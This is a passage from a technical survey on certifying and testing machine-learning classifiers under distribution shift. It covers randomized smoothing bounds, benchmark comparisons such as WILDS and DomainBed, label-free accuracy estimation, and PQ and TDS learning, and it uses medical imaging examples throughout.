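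The formula holds for every radius, so a developer can compute it at several and take the lowest result. Combining several radii can lower the result further. Suppose 88% of examples have a certificate of at least 0.5, and 80% have one of at least 1. In the worst case, the shift moves the examples that need the least movement to be misclassified. The 12% with certificates below 0.5 may need almost none. The 8% between 0.5 and 1 need at least 0.5 each, which takes up 0.04 of the average movement of 0.1. The remaining 0.06 is enough to move another 6% of examples by 1, so the error is at most 12% + 8% + 6% = 26%.

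Estimating c from 10,000 held-out examples adds a sampling error of up to 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. If each smoothing certificate can fail with probability 0.1%, those failures add another 0.1 points.

### Certificates for a whole distribution

Certifying each image by smoothing can take 100,000 runs of the network per image. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, need only one run per image because they bound the average accuracy directly. Their model adds noise to each input once and returns the network's answer for that single copy. If Q lies within Wasserstein distance ε of P and the noise is Gaussian, the model's accuracy falls by at most

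ψ(ε) = 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1

ψ(t) is the total variation distance between the distributions of noisy copies of two inputs that are a distance t apart. Moving an input by t therefore changes the chance of a correct answer by at most ψ(t). Averaging this bound over all inputs gives the theorem, because ψ is concave and so the average of ψ(t) is at most ψ of the average distance.

With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, accuracy falls by at most 8 points. Suppose again that 80% of examples have a correct label with a certificate of radius 1. At this noise level, that radius requires a vote of at least 0.977, so a single noisy copy gets the right label at least 0.8 × 0.977 = 78% of the time. The error under the shift is then at most 22% + 8% = 30%, the same as the bound from Markov's inequality. For a shift of 0.5, Kumar and colleagues' theorem limits the error to 60%, while Markov's inequality gives 70%.

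The theorem makes no assumption about the network, so its bound holds however steep the network is. At σ = 0.5, accuracy can change by at most 0.8 per unit of distance, whereas the product of spectral norms for the earlier ten-layer network was 1,024.

Noise can also protect against changes that move an image far in pixel space. A colour shift multiplies each of the red, green and blue channels by 2 raised to some power, then rescales the image so that its brightest value is 1. Kumar and colleagues add noise to these three powers instead of the pixels, and measure the distance between two images by the length of the vector of powers. Doubling the red channel alone is then a shift of length 1. With noise of standard deviation 1 in the powers, an average shift of 0.1 lowers accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and an average shift of 1 lowers it by at most 38.

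For colour shifts, an even better randomisation is to keep only one randomly chosen channel and rescale it, because multiplying the channels by any positive factors then makes no difference. On CIFAR-10 this gave a certified accuracy of 87.1% for colour shifts of any size. Computing a certificate from 100,000 samples took about 25 seconds, with 99.9% confidence in the estimate of accuracy on P.

The certificate depends on knowing the type of change. Kumar and colleagues require that applying two transformations in a row is equivalent to applying one whose power is the sum of theirs, which holds for their colour shifts. They concede that fixed distances of this kind may not suit more complicated shifts, and leave changes in weather, user preferences and facial expressions to future work. They also assume that changing an image does not change its label.

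Noise also helps with the certificate of Sinha and colleagues, which excludes ReLU networks because it needs a smooth loss. Yang and colleagues show that, even for ReLU networks, averaging a loss between 0 and M over Gaussian noise makes it smooth, with a slope that changes by at most 2M/σ² per unit of distance.

None of these certificates suits a change in the mix of cases, which can happen without any image changing. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) covers such changes with the Hellinger distance. For discrete distributions P and Q, this is √(1 − B), where the overlap B is the sum of √(P(z)Q(z)) over all outcomes z. The paper derives a computable bound on the worst expected loss over all distributions within a given Hellinger distance of P. The loss must be bounded, but the model can be a black box, so the method needs neither its weights nor added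 noise.

For an error rate, the worst case has a simple formula:

err_Q(h) ≤ sin²( arcsin √err_P(h) + arccos B )

This holds as long as the sum of the two angles is at most 90 degrees. Beyond that, the bound is 100%.

In the breast data, 46% of cases at Duke and 26% at Emory are malignant. If only the class frequencies differ, B is 0.978, and a model with 5% error at Duke has at most 18% error at Emory. This bound uses only B, so it covers every shift of the same size, including ones that concentrate on the model's errors. If we also use the fact that only the class frequencies change, the largest density ratio is 1.37 and the error is at most 6.9%.

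A Hellinger certificate can also cover a change in the labelling rule if the distance is between joint distributions of inputs and labels, but measuring that distance requires labels from Q. Like a cap on the density ratio, the certificate is useless if a new scanner alters every image so that none of the altered images could have come from P, because B is then zero.

### A 2026 proposal for certified learning

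Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, set out to connect network verification with guarantees about shift. Their main bound is

average loss on Q ≤ average loss on P + ρ × L_loss × L_model

It needs four inputs:

- the average loss on P, which labelled examples can estimate;
- a limit ρ on the Wasserstein distance between the inputs under P and under Q, chosen in advance or estimated from unlabelled data;
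- L_loss, the most the loss can change per unit of output;
- L_model, the most the output can change per unit of input.

The preprint assumes covariate shift, but this is not enough to make its bound hold. Suppose the correct label is 0 for scores below 0.5 and 1 for scores above it. Scores are uniform between 0.4 and 0.5 under P, and between 0.5 and 0.6 under Q. The labelling rule is the same under both, so the assumption is met, and ρ is 0.1. A model that always outputs 0 has no errors on P, and its L_model is zero. The bound on its loss under Q is therefore zero, but the model is wrong on every input from Q.

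The proof mistakenly compares the loss at two inputs as if both had the same distribution of labels. The bound is correct if each example keeps its label as it moves, as Kumar and colleagues assume, but then it is the Lipschitz bound that Gao and colleagues gave in 2017. Another repair is to assume that the label probabilities change in total variation by at most K per unit of distance. For losses between 0 and 1, this adds ρK to the bound, and K has to come from knowledge of the subject.

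Limiting how much a model's output varies over a region does not limit its slope in the same way, because the output can rise steeply over a short distance and stay flat elsewhere. Gokavarapu and colleagues make a separate error when they link their work to verification. They claim that if a verifier limits the variation over a region containing a ball of radius r, dividing that limit by r gives a limit on the slope. For example, 100·max(0, x) − 100·max(0, x − 0.001) varies by only 0.1 for x between −1 and 1. Here r is 1, so the claimed limit on the slope is 0.1, but the slope just above zero is 100. Computing L_model therefore requires a method that bounds slopes directly.

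The results on additive models, which are sums of functions of one input each, are more useful. If each input has its own range, the model's largest output is the sum of the functions' largest values. A function that only rises or only falls reaches its largest value at one end of its range, so verifying a model made of such functions takes only a few evaluations.

The preprint contains no experiments. Its largest example is a network with 50 inputs, 200 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. This network has 12,000 weights, and VGG-16 has more than 11,000 times as many. The preprint estimates how much computation verification would take for the example network but reports no verified result. It also does not settle how to estimate ρ well from samples when there are many inputs. Its worked example of distribution shift has a single input and certifies only the change between two finite samples.

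### Real shifts and the certified set

Many harmless changes are larger than the certificates allow. Raising every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 1% of the range moves the image by a distance of 3.9, more than three times the certified radius of 1.16. One benchmark in the 2026 verification contest covers camera movements in indoor scenes, but its typical limits are a hundredth of a millimetre in position and 0.00025 degrees in rotation, much less than a robot's camera will move.

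Another benchmark represents the shift with a learned model, a neural network that generates slanted versions of a handwritten digit. A few numbers control the alteration, and the verifier checks the generator and classifier together for every setting of those numbers within some range. This check can cover large, realistic changes, but only those the generator produces.

Calibrating a certificate on actual alterations requires neither a fixed distance nor a generator. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) use the margin between a network's two highest output scores. An alteration can change the label only if this margin is at most √2 times the distance that the alteration moves the vector of output scores. They apply six mild alterations, such as a small rotation or JPEG compression, to each image in a set and record the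 largest value of √2 times this distance. With 999 images and a tolerance of 1%, the threshold is the 990th smallest of the recorded values. The rule certifies a new image if its margin exceeds the threshold, and at most 1% of new images will both receive a certificate and change label under one of the six alterations.

This limit held in all 84 runs. It applies only when the new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images, so a hospital should calibrate on its own scans, which do not need labels. The rule certifies only that predictions are stable, not that they are correct. On a set of retinal scans, Kalita and Singh found many wrong predictions that survived the alterations.

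Paired scans from the old and new machines, suggested earlier for choosing a Wasserstein radius, can also show whether a real shift lies within the certified set. If none of 300 randomly chosen pairs differs by as much as the radius r, then with 95% confidence at most 1% of such pairs do. This 1% can replace the term m/r in the error bound. The distances may be large just because the patient lay in a slightly different position. If software is used to align the scans, it becomes part of the system that needs a guarantee.

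A larger radius is not always better, because a small change can alter the correct label. Suppose a tumour appears on a greyscale scan as nine pixels that are each 0.3 brighter than their surroundings. Erasing it changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 0.3 × √9 = 0.9. If a classifier labels the original scan "cancer" with a certified radius of 1.16, it must also give that label to the scan without the tumour. The radius has to stay below the smallest change that alters the correct diagnosis, and someone who can read the scans has to determine that limit.

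## Testing a model on shifts it was not trained for

A certificate covers only shifts that developers can describe as a distance or a list of transformations. Natural shifts, which occur when data comes from another place, time or source, seldom fit such a description. Developers therefore use labelled data from a new source to test how a model handles them.

### Designing the test

The test data should come from sources not used in training. If developers pool scans from five hospitals and split them at random, the test measures accuracy only on new scans from those hospitals. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) instead held out a whole hospital from Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from five hospitals used to train tumour detectors. A model trained in the standard way was 93.2% accurate on new images from the training hospitals and 70.3% on images from the held-out one.

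When a guarantee is meant to cover new hospitals, the sample size is the number of hospitals tested, not the number of scans. Suppose developers fix a model, test it at 20 hospitals drawn at random from all those that might use it, and find an error below 10% at every one. Ignoring sampling error within each hospital, they can then say with 95% confidence that at most 14% of all the hospitals have an error of 10% or more. If they test only one hospital, that limit rises from 14% to 95%, however many scans the hospital supplies.

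A low score at a new source can also mean that its cases are harder. Koh and colleagues check this where they can by training a second model on a mixture that includes data from the test source. When the task was to find wheat heads in photographs of fields, the second model scored 63.3% on the new regions and the original scored 49.6%. Both models were tested on the same regions, so harder images cannot explain the 13.7-point gap. But in data on police stops in New York, models did worse for some racial groups and locations even when trained specifically on them. Koh and colleagues attribute this to noisier data rather than distribution shift.

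Developers should also decide before the test how they will choose among versions of a model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a training method for new domains is incomplete without such a rule. They compare three:

- choose the version with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training sources;
- leave out each training source in turn, train on the rest, and choose the settings with the highest average accuracy on the source left out;
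- choose the version with the highest accuracy on labelled examples from the test source.

The rule for choosing a model can determine which method appears better. On Colored MNIST, where the colours are misleading, IRM averaged 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5% when models were chosen using labels from the test source. When they were chosen using held-out training data, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. IRM's apparent advantage therefore depended on labels that nobody would have before deployment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept the third rule, which uses those labels, as a valid basis for a benchmark.

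Studies disagree about whether to choose a model using validation data from the training sources or from separate sources. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got higher accuracy on new sources with validation data from the training sources. Koh and colleagues did at least as well with separate sources, such as cameras used neither for training nor for the final test. They suggest that the number of sources may explain the difference. Their wildlife dataset has 323 cameras, whereas Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz often had only four sources, which were as unlike one another as cartoons and photographs.

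### Effective robustness

A new training method may raise accuracy on the deployment distribution Q only because it also raises accuracy on the training distribution P. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate the two effects. They fit a curve β to ordinarily trained models, which gives the accuracy on Q to expect from a model with a given accuracy on P. The effective robustness of a model f is

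ρ(f) = acc_Q(f) − β(acc_P(f))

where acc_P and acc_Q are its accuracies on the two distributions. Relative robustness is the change in accuracy on Q when developers apply the new method to an existing model.

Suppose that for ordinary models the shift halves the odds of a correct answer. A model with 90% accuracy on P has odds of 9 to 1, which fall to 4.5 to 1, or 81.8% accuracy, on Q. A model with 80% accuracy falls to 66.7%. Taori and colleagues illustrate their definitions with one model that scores 90% on P and 76% on Q, and another that scores 80% and 75%. On this curve, the first has an effective robustness of −5.8 points and the second +8.3. But if applying a new method to the first model produced the second, the method's relative robustness is −1 point, and a hospital with data from Q would get higher accuracy without it. A useful method has to have both positive effective robustness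 and positive relative robustness.

### From synthetic to natural shifts

Taori and colleagues used these measures to test whether robustness to changes made by a program carries over to natural shifts. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 trained in the ordinary way and 86 that used a robustness method, such as adversarial training or special augmentation. One of the natural shifts was ImageNetV2, a new test set built by following the original procedure as closely as possible. People are about equally accurate on the old and new images, so a large drop in a model's accuracy is due to the model.

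Among models not trained in the standard way, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. A high score on a corruption benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model will be robust on a new collection of photographs.

Adversarially trained models showed effective robustness to one kind of natural shift, the small differences between neighbouring video frames. It averaged 6.7 and 4.9 points on two video datasets. But their average relative robustness, measured for ResNet-50 models, was −8.5 and −0.7 points, because they had lost so much ordinary accuracy.

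Results also varied with the shift. On ImageNet-R, which contains sculptures, paintings and other renditions of objects, a combination of DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. One adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7. These methods make models rely less on fine texture, which changes in a painting but stays mostly the same in a new set of photographs.

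Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. The best such model reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another model, trained on 300 times as many images as ImageNet has, had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

How a test set is built can distort these comparisons. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that one ResNet-50 misclassified, so its images are much harder for that model than for more accurate ones. Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A.

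### Comparisons with ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare methods that learn from several domains. Its first version had nine methods and seven image datasets. For each method and each held-out domain, they tried 20 random choices of settings. They repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives average accuracy on the held-out domains under the three selection rules. The CORAL method matches the means and covariances of the representations across domains.

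| Method | Held-out training data | Leave one source out | Labels from the test source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |

No method's average was more than one point above that of ordinary training under any rule. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four of the datasets, probably because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning. They caution that other methods might improve with the same changes.

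WILDS consists of ten datasets with shifts from practice. Koh and colleagues compared the same four methods on them. These are some of the results, where the first column gives the score of ordinary training without the shift:

| Dataset and measure | No shift | Ordinary training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours at a new hospital, accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
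| Animals at new cameras, F1 score | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Land use in later satellite images, accuracy in the worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Toxic comments, accuracy in the worst group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

For the toxic comments, "no shift" means average accuracy over all comments. The toxic comments are the only one of the ten datasets where the special methods clearly helped. The shift there is a change in the mix of known groups, which group DRO was designed to handle. CORAL and IRM helped because the team's versions also sampled the minority groups more often. The test data in the other datasets include new sources, so a guarantee about mixtures of the old sources does not apply.

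Koh and colleagues included in WILDS only datasets where the shift caused a large drop in performance, and they describe several others where it did not. Researchers can therefore use WILDS to test whether a method reduces such a drop, but not to estimate how often one will occur at a new site.

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) made the same comparison on clinical data while gradually strengthening a misleading feature. The special methods significantly outperformed ordinary training only when the feature was so strong that ordinary training relied on it completely and did worse than chance after it reversed. Even then, the special methods did much worse than a model trained without the feature.

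Liu, Wang and colleagues assembled WhyShift in 2023 from tables of US census, road-accident and taxi records. They found that concept shift was the most common type in these data, although most research concerns covariate shift. Methods based on DRO did no better overall than ordinary ones.

DRO can fail here. Suppose 60% of people with a certain age, job and education earn more than $50,000 in one state, but only 30% do in another. The best prediction for them in the first state is "yes", which is wrong for 40% of them there and 70% in the second state. DRO that allows for changes in the mix of people gives this profile more or less weight but leaves the 60% unchanged, so the best prediction is still "yes". To correct the prediction for the second state, developers need labels from that state or another variable, such as the local cost of living, that accounts for the difference.

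### Accuracy on the line

The curve β is useful only if ordinary models lie fairly close to it. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Accuracy on the Line* with more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern networks. They plotted Φ⁻¹(acc_Q) against Φ⁻¹(acc_P), where Φ⁻¹ is the function used earlier in the smoothing certificates, and often found almost a straight line. The share of variance explained by the line, R², was 0.996 for ImageNetV2, 0.997 for a similar new version of the CIFAR-10 test set, and 0.984 for the satellite images in WILDS.

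On the new CIFAR-10 test set, changing the regularisation strength, training length or number of training examples only moved a model along the line. So a penalty that improved accuracy on this shift did so by improving accuracy on P.

Miller and colleagues prove that a line appears in a simple model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has mean yμ and independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions. Under Q, the mean becomes y(αμ + βΔ), where Δ is a random direction of length 1 and β is now just a number, and the noise becomes γσ. For a linear classifier with a weight vector θ of length 1, accuracy on P is Φ(θ·μ/σ). Substituting the new mean and noise gives

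Φ⁻¹(acc_Q) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc_P) + β(θ·Δ)/(γσ)

The last term moves a classifier off the line. If Δ is independent of θ, the two are almost at right angles in high dimensions, and the term is of order 1/√d. In that case, with α/γ = 0.7, β/(γσ) = 0.5 and d = 100,000, a classifier with 95% accuracy on P has 87.5% accuracy on Q, and with 95% probability the last term changes this by less than 0.1 percentage points. But an adversary who knows θ can choose Δ to point directly opposite to θ, which lowers the accuracy to 74%. The line describes shifts that are independent of the model, so it gives no guarantee about accuracy under attack.

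The theorem also assumes that the shape of the noise's covariance stays the same. When Miller and colleagues added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images, R² was 0.93 if the noise had the same covariance as the images and 0.44 if it was equally strong in every direction. In a version of their model with the second kind of noise, a norm penalty does improve robustness beyond the line, as expected from the earlier result that such noise itself acts as a norm penalty.

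### When the line fails

In Miller and colleagues' experiments on Camelyon17, models that were 95% accurate at the training hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% accurate at the new one. A test on P cannot distinguish between these models. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found that accuracy at the new hospital can fall as accuracy at the old ones rises. They took ten networks pretrained on Camelyon17 and retrained the last layer of each for 1 to 10 epochs, with ten random seeds. They also trained sets of 24 last layers with a penalty that made them rely on different features. For nearly every pretrained network, the models most accurate at the new hospital were not the most accurate on P. The pattern disappeared when the team plotted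 all ten networks together and kept only models trained for ten epochs, which may explain why earlier studies missed it.

Accuracy on P and accuracy under shift were also inversely related on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds. The reason is easiest to see in Colored MNIST, where relying more on colour raises accuracy in training and lowers it in the test. Choosing the model with the best validation score on P then selects one that does worse under the shift.

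Errors in the training labels can also cause models that are more accurate on the original distribution to be less accurate on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), the correlation between the two accuracies on a version of Colored MNIST was positive with few wrong labels and negative with many. Adding label noise to satellite images also made the correlation negative, but it stayed positive when training stopped before the networks had fitted every noisy label. A team with unreliable labels therefore has a reason to stop training early, even if its validation score doesn't show a benefit.

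The line may be so common partly because of the choice of benchmarks. *Spawrious* (2023) points out that most datasets in DomainBed and WILDS contain no explicit misleading feature whose relation to the label reverses in the test. The satellite test, for instance, uses later images but does not reverse anything learned from the earlier ones. Waterbirds and CelebA have misleading features, but their test data do not come from a new source. The strong results of ordinary training on DomainBed are therefore little evidence of how it would perform at a hospital where such a feature reverses.

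In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) examined benchmarks that contain misleading features. They found that the best methods on one benchmark often perform poorly on another, and that some benchmarks are not meaningful measures of a method's performance. They advise choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the problem at hand.

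Averages can hide a failure even when models that do better on the usual test generally do better on shifted data too. Teney and colleagues cite a subset of CIFAR-10 images on which classifiers that do better on the usual test do worse. In the WILDS satellite data, a model was 55.3% accurate on images from the Americas and 32.8% on images from Africa. The gap did not appear on images from the training years, so testing the shifts in region and time separately would have missed it.

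### Models pretrained on web-scale data

Many classifiers now start from a model pretrained on a very large set of web images. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, learned to match images with their captions and can classify an image by comparing it with a written description of each class. It lost much less accuracy than ImageNet models on many of the standard shifts. But for such a model P includes the pretraining data, which may already contain images from the supposedly new test domain.

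Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested in two studies how CLIP's accuracy depends on the images it was trained on. In the first, they removed web images that closely resembled the test images and retrained CLIP, which kept most of its accuracy. In the second, from 2024, they removed drawings, paintings and other renditions and trained CLIP on natural photographs alone. Its accuracy on renditions then fell to about that of models trained on ImageNet. The main reason for CLIP's success was therefore training on the same kinds of image as those in the test, rather than on close copies of them.

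*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) controlled the mixture of domains in the training data and confirmed that greater domain diversity helps, but training on some classes from a domain did not always help with that domain's other classes. For example, a model trained on sketches of some animals may still fail on sketches of others.

Older benchmarks have lost some of their value. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) describes the standard ones as too easy for large models, possibly because the pretraining data contain their images, and tests CLIP on a wider range of datasets instead. Models may also have seen corruptions like those in ImageNet-C during pretraining, since blurred and heavily compressed pictures are common on the web. To address this, Fanfei Li and colleagues introduced LAION-C in 2025, with six kinds of distortion designed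 to be unusual even in web data. These distortions were hard for current models, but the best models still matched or outperformed the best human observers.

Better pretraining has not made the special training methods reliable. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) compares nine methods under standardised conditions on inputs of several kinds, such as images combined with other signals. It attributes many of the gains published before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests classifiers that detect malicious prompts. For one built on the language model Llama-3.1-8B, holding out whole datasets revealed a gap of 8.4 points. Six standard remedies on this model and a seventh on a larger one changed held-out accuracy by −1.75 to +0.7 points, although the tuning was not exhaustive.

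A hospital that uses a pretrained model often cannot find out what data the model was trained on. The hospital's own unpublished scans, or scans made after the model was trained, are a safer test than a public benchmark, which the training data may have included.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labels from a new site may take months or years to arrive, so researchers have tried to estimate accuracy there from unlabelled inputs. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose average thresholded confidence (ATC):

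1. Give each held-out example from P a score for the model's confidence, such as the probability of its predicted class.
2. Find the threshold at which the share of examples below it equals the model's error. If the error is 10%, a tenth of the scores must lie below the threshold.
3. Apply the same threshold to unlabelled inputs from Q. If 18% of them score below it, the estimated error is 18%.

The ATC estimate is correct only if the share of low scores still matches the share of errors after the shift. If the model is confidently wrong about every patient with a new implant, ATC will miss those errors.

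Garg and colleagues prove that some assumption about the shift is unavoidable. Even with perfect knowledge of P and of the inputs under Q, one can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on Q only if the assumptions leave a single possible labelling rule for Q. If two rules remain, both fit the available data, but some classifier has a different error rate under each.

No method of estimating a model's error from unlabelled data works for both covariate shift and label shift. Suppose half the training patients have cancer, and a marker appears in 90% of those with cancer and 30% of the others. A model that predicts cancer whenever the marker is present has an error of 20%. At a new hospital, 36% of patients have the marker. If only the class frequencies have changed (label shift), 10% of patients there have cancer and the error has risen to 28%. If instead the probability of cancer given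 the marker result has stayed the same (covariate shift), the error has fallen to 17%. Unlabelled data cannot show which of these is true.

ATC's estimates were often accurate in experiments. The table gives the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. The average confidence method estimates accuracy as the model's mean confidence. The disagreement method estimates error as the share of inputs on which two separately trained networks disagree.

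| Shift | ATC | Average confidence | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 0.8 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Satellite images in WILDS | 2.7 | 12.8 | 5.7 |
| Amazon reviews by new users | 1.6 | 2.4 | 17.9 |
| New subtypes of 17 classes of living things | 11.4 | 26.1 | 23.5 |
| New subtypes of 26 classes of objects | 18.3 | 29.9 | 29.6 |

These versions of ATC and average confidence first recalibrate the model's confidence on data from P. ATC had the lowest error in every row, but its error was largest for new subtypes, where a hospital would most need a warning. The figures are averages over past tests, so they do not bound the error of the next estimate.

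Disagreement between two networks does not reveal the mistakes they share. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that where models' accuracies on P and Q lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree tend to lie on nearly the same line. Measuring agreement needs no labels, so developers can use it to estimate the line and then predict a model's accuracy on Q from its accuracy on P. This again assumes that the accuracies follow such a line.

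Rosenfeld and Garg turned disagreement into a bound in 2023. For a fixed model h, they train a second classifier h′, the critic, to agree with h on P and disagree with it on Q as much as possible. If the true rise in error from P to Q is no larger than the rise in disagreement that the critic achieves, then

err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + Q(h ≠ h′) − P(h ≠ h′)

In the earlier example of density scores, where three quarters of the scores under Q are in the lower half, h has a threshold of 0.45 and an error of 5% on P. The best critic labels every scan "cancer". It disagrees with h on 45% of scans under P and 67.5% under Q, so the bound is 5% + 22.5% = 27.5%. The bound using the divergence D was 30%, and the true error on Q is 7.5%.

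The new bound is only slightly lower here, but it is much easier to estimate. Developers can train the critic on one part of the data and measure disagreement on another. With 10,000 labelled examples from P and 10,000 unlabelled inputs from Q in the second part, Hoeffding's inequality adds about 4 percentage points to the bound at 95% confidence. By comparison, the sampling term in Ben-David and colleagues' theorem was 900 points for 6,000 reviews.

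The condition on the critic is still an assumption about the unseen labels. In the alternating-points example, a model that labels everything 0 has no errors on P, and no critic with a threshold can increase its rate of disagreement with the model by more than 1 percentage point from P to Q. The bound on the model's error on Q is therefore 1%, but if the deployment points all have label 1, the model gets every one wrong.

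## Learning algorithms that may refuse a shifted test set

The impossibility theorems do not apply to a learner that may refuse some inputs. Such a learner can guarantee a low error even if the deployment distribution Q has no inputs in common with the training distribution P. The guarantee still requires that one rule f from a known class H labels the inputs of both.

For example, suppose each scan has a score, and the correct label is "cancer" if the score lies in some unknown interval. Under P, scores are uniform between 0 and 1, and scans scoring above 0.6 show cancer. Under Q, half the scores are uniform between 0 and 1, and half are uniform between 1 and 2. The training data show that the interval starts at about 0.6, but not where it ends. If it ends at 1, all scans scoring between 1 and 2 are healthy, and if it ends at 2, they all show cancer. Any label for such a scan is wrong in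 one of these cases, so a learner that must label every scan has an error of at least 25% on Q in at least one case. A learner that refuses to label scans scoring above 1 makes almost no errors in either case.

Refusing every input would also prevent errors, so a useful guarantee has to limit refusals. It can limit them under P but not under Q, which might consist entirely of scores above 1.

### PQ learning

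Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, introduced PQ learning, in which the learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. It returns a classifier h and a selector s. The system answers if s(x) = 1 and refuses if s(x) = 0. With probability at least 1 − δ over the data, both of these must hold:

Q( s(x) = 1 and h(x) ≠ f(x) ) ≤ ε

P( s(x) = 0 ) ≤ ε

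The error here is a share of all inputs from Q, not just those the system answers. So if ε is 5% and the system refuses 90% of inputs from Q, half of its answers may be wrong.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, note that the refusal rate under Q is at most the rate under P plus the total variation distance between P and Q. If 10% of deployed patients have a new implant and the rest resemble the training patients, the system refuses at most 10% + ε of them. The refusal rate can be lower than this limit. If the label in the example depended on a single threshold at 0.6, every score above 1 would indicate cancer, and the learner would not need to refuse any of those scores.

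Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, works roughly as follows:

1. Train a classifier h that fits every training example.
2. Search H for a classifier c that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test inputs, not counting those already refused.
3. Refuse every input on which c and h disagree, and return to step 2. Stop when the search finds no such c.

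In the interval example, h might label scores from 0.6 to 1 as cancer, while c might label those from 0.6 to 2 as cancer. They disagree only between 1 and 2, so Rejectron refuses to classify scores in that range.

The errors are few because f agrees with h on the training examples and is therefore a candidate for c. When the search stops, f and h disagree on at most a fraction ε of the test inputs, not counting refusals.

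The refusals under P are few because no training example falls in the refused region. If T classifiers define that region, H has VC dimension d and there are n training examples, then Goldwasser and colleagues bound the refusal rate on new inputs from P by

( d(T + 1) log(2n) + log(1/δ) ) / n

Each round refuses more than a share ε of the test inputs, so the number of rounds, T, is below 1/ε. A smaller ε therefore allows more rounds and more refusals. The two rates balance near ε = √(2d log(2n)/n). With base-2 logarithms, this is 7.6% for intervals (d = 2) and 10,000 examples. For the linear classifiers in the earlier study of product reviews (d = 1,601), reaching 5% requires about 33 million examples.

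The guarantee holds even if an attacker who knows the whole system picks the test inputs. The attacker may change each example by any amount, whereas adversarial training assumes a limit on the change. Unfamiliar inputs can make the system refuse, but its error stays within the bound.

The search in step 2 of Rejectron is NP-hard even for very simple classes. Kalai and Kanade's alternative, Slice-and-Dice, needs an easier search. It trains h and splits the inputs by whether h labels them 1 or 0. Within each part, it trains classifiers to flag inputs from Q but almost none from P, and it refuses whatever they flag.

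The split is necessary. Suppose H contains the straight lines through the origin of a plane, P consists of two opposite points u and −u, and Q also includes v and −v. The labels of u and −u don't determine those of v and −v, so the system must refuse v and −v. But every line through the origin puts v and −v on opposite sides, so no classifier in H can flag both. After the split, each part contains only one point of each pair, so a line can separate v from u.

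Kalai and Kanade prove that PQ learning is equivalent to "reliable" learning, where a classifier must make almost no false alarms and miss as few cases as the best classifier in H that makes none. Conjunctions, rules such as "over 60 and a smoker", are easy to learn in the ordinary setting, but the equivalence implies that an efficient PQ learner for them would give an efficient ordinary learner for DNFs, which join several conjunctions with "or". Nobody has found such a DNF learner in decades of research.

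### TDS learning

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let the learner reject only the test set as a whole. A TDS learner either rejects or accepts and returns a classifier h. It must satisfy two conditions:

- Soundness: with probability at least 1 − δ, if the learner accepts, then Q( h(x) ≠ f(x) ) ≤ ε.
- Completeness: if the inputs have the same distribution under Q as under P, the learner accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

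Soundness must hold for every Q. Completeness is a much weaker requirement, since the learner may still reject a test set because of a trivial difference. At the hospital where 10% of patients have a new implant, a TDS learner may provide no classifier, whereas a PQ learner would still make predictions for most patients. "Tolerant" TDS learners must also accept when the total variation distance is small.

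Counting refusals can turn a PQ learner into a TDS learner. If the PQ learner refuses a fraction of more than 2ε of the test inputs, the TDS learner rejects the whole test set. Otherwise, the TDS learner uses h for every input, with an error of at most about 3ε.

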